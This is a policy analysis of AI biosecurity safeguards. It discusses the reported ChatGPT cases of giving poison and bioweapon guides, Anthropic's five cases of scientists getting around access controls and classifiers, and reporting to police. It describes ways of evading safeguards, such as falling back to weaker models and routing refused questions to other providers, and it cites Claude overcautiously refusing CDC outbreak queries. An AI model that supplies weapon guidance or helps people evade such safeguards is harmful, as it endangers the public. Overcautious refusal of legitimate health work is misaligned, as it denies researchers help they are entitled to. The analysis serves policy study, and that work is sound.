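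A company may need a wider margin around a safeguard when attackers can see whether it has blocked them. If the filter blocks only dangerous requests, an attacker may get around it with a small change. If it also blocks requests that come close, the attacker has to move much further from the original question, and the answer is likely to be less useful. The wider margin also blocks harmless users whose questions fall inside it.

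A company can reduce the need for a margin by deterring repeated attempts. Anthropic bills some developers for requests that its biology classifiers stop before the model has produced any output, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. As of September 2026, it charges for blocked requests in biology and two other categories because its false-positive rates are lowest there. That suggests the biology filter had become more accurate than the cybersecurity one, although Anthropic does not give the rates on its help page. With this billing, a customer can pay for a harmless question that the classifier blocked by mistake. Account reviews are a fairer deterrent, since a hundred failed attempts from one account are much more suspicious than a single one.

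Hidden safeguards create serious problems of their own. Users can't report mistakes they don't know about, so the company loses one of its main ways of finding them, and outsiders can't easily check a claim that mistakes are rare. Users may also rely on an answer that the system has deliberately made worse, which could be dangerous in biology and medicine. A doctor who asks about a drug and gets a secretly weakened answer has no reason to check a second source, as they would if the system showed that a weaker model had answered.

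## What use after release has shown

A company chooses its restrictions before it knows how people will use a model, so some of its mistakes show up only after release. The public learns about them mainly from journalists and the companies themselves. Two of the most detailed accounts appeared in 2026, one about ChatGPT and one about Claude.

### What people asked ChatGPT

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about making poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, writes that the Journal's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other labs, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. CybersecAsia lists ricin and vaccine-resistant measles among the subjects. Some users got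 step-by-step guides, which employees said a high school biology student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate".

Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian summary of the investigation, describes a user who asked a chatbot for ricin instructions, received a detailed guide, and then reportedly said they wanted to kill their parents.

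OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities, and US law did not require it to. The company told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. It also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It refers requests to the police when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. If both accounts are right, OpenAI decided that none of these hundreds of people posed such a danger.

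The investigation is good evidence that ChatGPT's restrictions failed repeatedly, but it does not give a failure rate. Hundreds of people asked, and only some of them got detailed instructions. The count also leaves out anyone whose requests went unnoticed. Pearl thought the Journal strongly implied that these were real users and not testers, but some of them may have been curious or writing fiction.

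It is also unclear which model gave the answers. CybersecAsia links the requests to a summer 2025 upgrade of ChatGPT, when OpenAI released both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's reasoning model, but did not rate GPT-5's fast model as High. If the fast model wrote the guides, OpenAI may have protected too few of its models. It would be more worrying if the reasoning model wrote them, because that would mean the High safeguards failed.

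The Decoder reports that executives warned staff against refusing too often to avoid blocking health researchers. This is a real problem. According to Digi.no, Claude refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen" when the CDC was trying to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship. The cruise ship detail, which Digi.no got second-hand, makes it more likely that the blocked CDC researchers were working on the Hondius outbreak. But a company can answer more questions from health researchers without giving anyone a guide to making poison.

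### Did OpenAI lower GPT-5's risk rating?

The Journal also reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn, even though employees kept finding problematic answers after the release. If the company relaxed its protections while employees were still finding such answers, that would be a serious failure.

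OpenAI's public documents do not show such a change. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025) covers the models that followed GPT-5. OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology and chemistry, as it had treated GPT-5 at launch, and was still applying the corresponding safeguards.

Both accounts could be true if the Journal meant an internal rating separate from the public one. OpenAI reportedly believed internally that GPT-5 could help people with little education, which was a stronger view than its public position that it had no definitive evidence and was acting as a precaution. OpenAI could have decided that the danger was smaller than it first thought and kept the precaution anyway.

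The Journal may also have meant one particular version of GPT-5. The addendum does little to clarify this, because it covers a fast model and a reasoning model and applies the High treatment to "GPT-5.1" without distinguishing them. However, OpenAI announced its first High rating for a fast model only in May 2026. OpenAI may instead have lowered the rating after 12 November, or lowered it earlier and then reversed the decision.

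The public accounts don't establish which model or rating the Journal meant. The addendum is the better evidence about OpenAI's public classification because it is first-hand and dated. It also makes the most alarming reading less likely, since OpenAI wrote that the safeguards remained in place. But it doesn't rule out an internal downgrade, and OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the date and reason for any change.

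### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of possible biological misuse among the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved working scientists who got around Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use Claude. None of the scientists used Fable or Mythos.

Several headlines described Anthropic as having blocked this work. In fact, its safeguards treated the five cases very differently.

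| Research | What the safeguards did | What Claude provided |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity | Blocked every request about the grant application | Editing help with research documents, after the first bans |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Help with planning, data analysis and writing |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block it | A complete draft of a grant application |
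| A collection of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Largely did not block it | Help developing both |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Largely did not block it | Help with the research and progress reports |

The chikungunya case began with a blocked request, which led Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions, access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May and shared its findings with other labs and government authorities. The operator returned within days. The platform also sent other companies' models questions that Claude would refuse, so a block by one company may only have moved the request elsewhere. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which other model received the questions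 or whether it answered.

In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these models gave limited, "primarily clerical" help. That seems to understate their role, because Claude also helped design studies and decide which experiments to do first. Even so, the researcher probably got much less help than a stronger model could have given. The case is some evidence that a company can reduce the danger by limiting the quality of help, even if the project continues.

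The orthopoxvirus case is less reassuring. Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. Anthropic's classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Anthropic also chose Opus 5 to answer the biology requests it blocks on Fable 5. A model that can help a professional virologist this much may be too capable to be a safe fallback.

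Anthropic said the classifier let the two toxin projects through by design, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The scientists on these projects were not novices, and they were working on new molecules that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned their accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries.

#### What the scientists intended

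Anthropic did not claim that any of the five meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but that such work at a military institution was concerning. In the last case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The request could be a sign of a weapons project or of a scientist protecting unpublished work.

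Two former US officials who reviewed the findings before publication were more certain. Andrew Weber, who once oversaw the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programmes, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a former CDC director, thought they were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using advanced AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

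Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the cases could not establish any link to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens cause disease naturally somewhere in the world, so scientists have good reason to study them, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. Koblentz said he would need to know the scientists' publications, institutions and funding. The scientists may have hidden their location to keep the work secret, or only to get the best available tools.

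Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check the most important context. The company also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A scientist at such an institution is therefore more likely to be doing routine work than building a weapon. But Anthropic did not need to prove bad intent to justify the bans, because it doesn't have to serve people who break its location rules.

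### Do these answers add danger?

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that outside testers have also obtained restricted material from major chatbots, and that scientists shared some of the transcripts with the New York Times. Developers replied that many of the tests used older models and that the answers did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm, according to GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology. The first reply is fair for current models, though the public may have been using the older ones at the time of the tests. The second reply, like OpenAI's High threshold, depends on the word "meaningfully," which neither defines.

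Pearl thought reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models. Members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for an attack. Pearl suggested that a good book on riding would have helped them as much. The Decoder considers it an open question whether chatbots create new risks by giving fast, tailored answers or only make existing information easier to find.

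The Journal's investigation can't answer that question. Its experts judged whether ChatGPT's instructions were accurate, and a toxicology textbook can be accurate too.

#### How much practical skill matters

Some scientists quoted by Ynetnews doubted that chatbots alone make biological weapons easy to produce, because making them takes laboratory skill. Soviet experience partly supports this view. Soviet production plants received extensive instructions and samples for anthrax and smallpox weapons but could not make the weapons until the original designers came to help.

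Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The example suggests that a determined person can learn some difficult practical work without joining a weapons programme. It is weaker evidence about viruses, which require different skills and must stay viable throughout the work.

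The Soviet example does not show that models are harmless either. The visiting designers could explain what was going wrong, and a model good at troubleshooting might do some of that. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the models of mid-2025 gave no clear benefit, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

In most of the cases in the Journal's investigation, the added danger was probably smaller than the phrase "deadly accurate" suggests. Most of the people asked about poisons, and offenders could already find ricin instructions online. Those who asked about viruses had more to gain from expert advice, but they would also have faced much harder laboratory work.

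The comparison with books doesn't fit Anthropic's cases nearly as well. Those scientists already had training and, in some cases, apparently laboratories and virus samples. Claude mainly saved them time. No book can draft a grant application in an hour, but saving time on writing helps a weapons programme much less than solving a laboratory problem.

The Institute for Security and Technology polled over 100 national security experts, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Seventy percent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Because the figure combines these two views, it doesn't show how many of the experts think current models are dangerous.

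Pearl's comparison may have been right for the models of summer 2025, but it will not stay true for long if models keep improving. Pearl also warned that models anyone can run without guardrails could have today's restricted abilities, perhaps within two years.

### Why prevented attacks are hard to count

Although a dangerous answer in a user's chat history shows that a restriction failed, a company can't tell whether blocking a request prevented an attack. The user might have just been curious, failed anyway, or gone on to another model.

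A company can count the people it blocks when they ask how to make a weapon, but it has almost no way to learn what share of them would otherwise have carried out an attack. Suppose it blocks 500 people (all figures here are invented). If one in 1,000 would have carried out an attack, the company has prevented half an attack on average. If one in a million would have, it has prevented 0.0005 of an attack.

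Changes over time are also hard to interpret. A company that reports twice as many cases as the year before may have more malicious users, more users of every kind, or better detection. Anthropic chose its five cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such research is on Claude.

For the same reason, the cases provide only limited support for Anthropic's conclusion that its classifiers "robustly guard" the subjects they are designed to restrict. Anthropic based this conclusion on the chikungunya and bird flu cases, and it discovered the first because a classifier blocked a request. If someone got past a classifier and nobody noticed, no report would include that case.

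Anthropic treated the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get around its access controls, not as evidence of imminent biological threats. That conclusion is reasonable, and it is useful even without an estimate of prevented attacks because it identifies a weakness the company can fix.

### How a case changes the safeguards

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page explains how the company handles possible misuse. The company learns of suspicious activity from its own detection tools and enforcement staff, from intelligence partners, and from public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who they were. The company bans the accounts and uses the findings to strengthen its defences.

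The clearest recent example concerns conventional weapons. Anthropic investigated groups that had used Claude to develop software for missiles and armed drones, and it recently introduced new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives.

The biology cases are harder to use for improving a classifier. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, so it can't allow all the beneficial research while blocking all the harmful research. The company now thinks trusted access is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. Weber also wanted to limit these tools to trusted researchers.

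Anthropic also argued that companies need to keep some records of conversations, because part of the activity in the chikungunya case ran through a service that kept none. This argument supports Anthropic's rule of keeping traffic from Fable-class models for 30 days.

### When companies tell the police

Banning an account doesn't stop a person who is planning violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company investigates in more depth if its reviewers see signs of serious harm in a flagged conversation, and it notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

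The best-documented example of this decision involves a shooting rather than a poison. In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Van Dort (2026) recounts in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that OpenAI had banned the suspect from ChatGPT in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and the company decided that the material did not meet its criteria for notifying the police.

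O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. The company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" at the time. It had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. After the police named the attacker, the company also discovered that the attacker had used a second account. O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return and a direct line to Canadian police.

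OpenAI banned at least some of the people in the Journal's investigation in the same period, so it may have judged them by the older criteria. A user who asks for ricin and then talks about killing their parents has named both a method and a target. If Digi.no's account is accurate, a company today seems to have little reason not to report such a person.

Reporting everyone who asks about poison would be a mistake. Most of them are probably harmless, and police who received thousands of weak reports would have less time for the serious ones. People might also stop asking legitimate questions about overdoses or accidental poisoning if they feared being reported. A stated wish to hurt someone is a much better reason for a report than the subject of the question.

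In the United States, AI companies largely decide for themselves whether to report questions about making weapons. No federal law obliges them to, according to CybersecAsia. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing its cases but said the bad news was that "those efforts were voluntary".

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities, and 48 hours to report the most serious cases to congressional leaders. A bill introduced in May by Representative Nathaniel Moran would require companies to report evidence of dangerous threats. Moran's bill seems closer to the problem in the Journal's investigation, because a user can threaten someone without the model having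 any new or dangerous capability. Its effect would depend on how it defines a threat, since a company required to report only credible threats would still have to decide which ones are credible.
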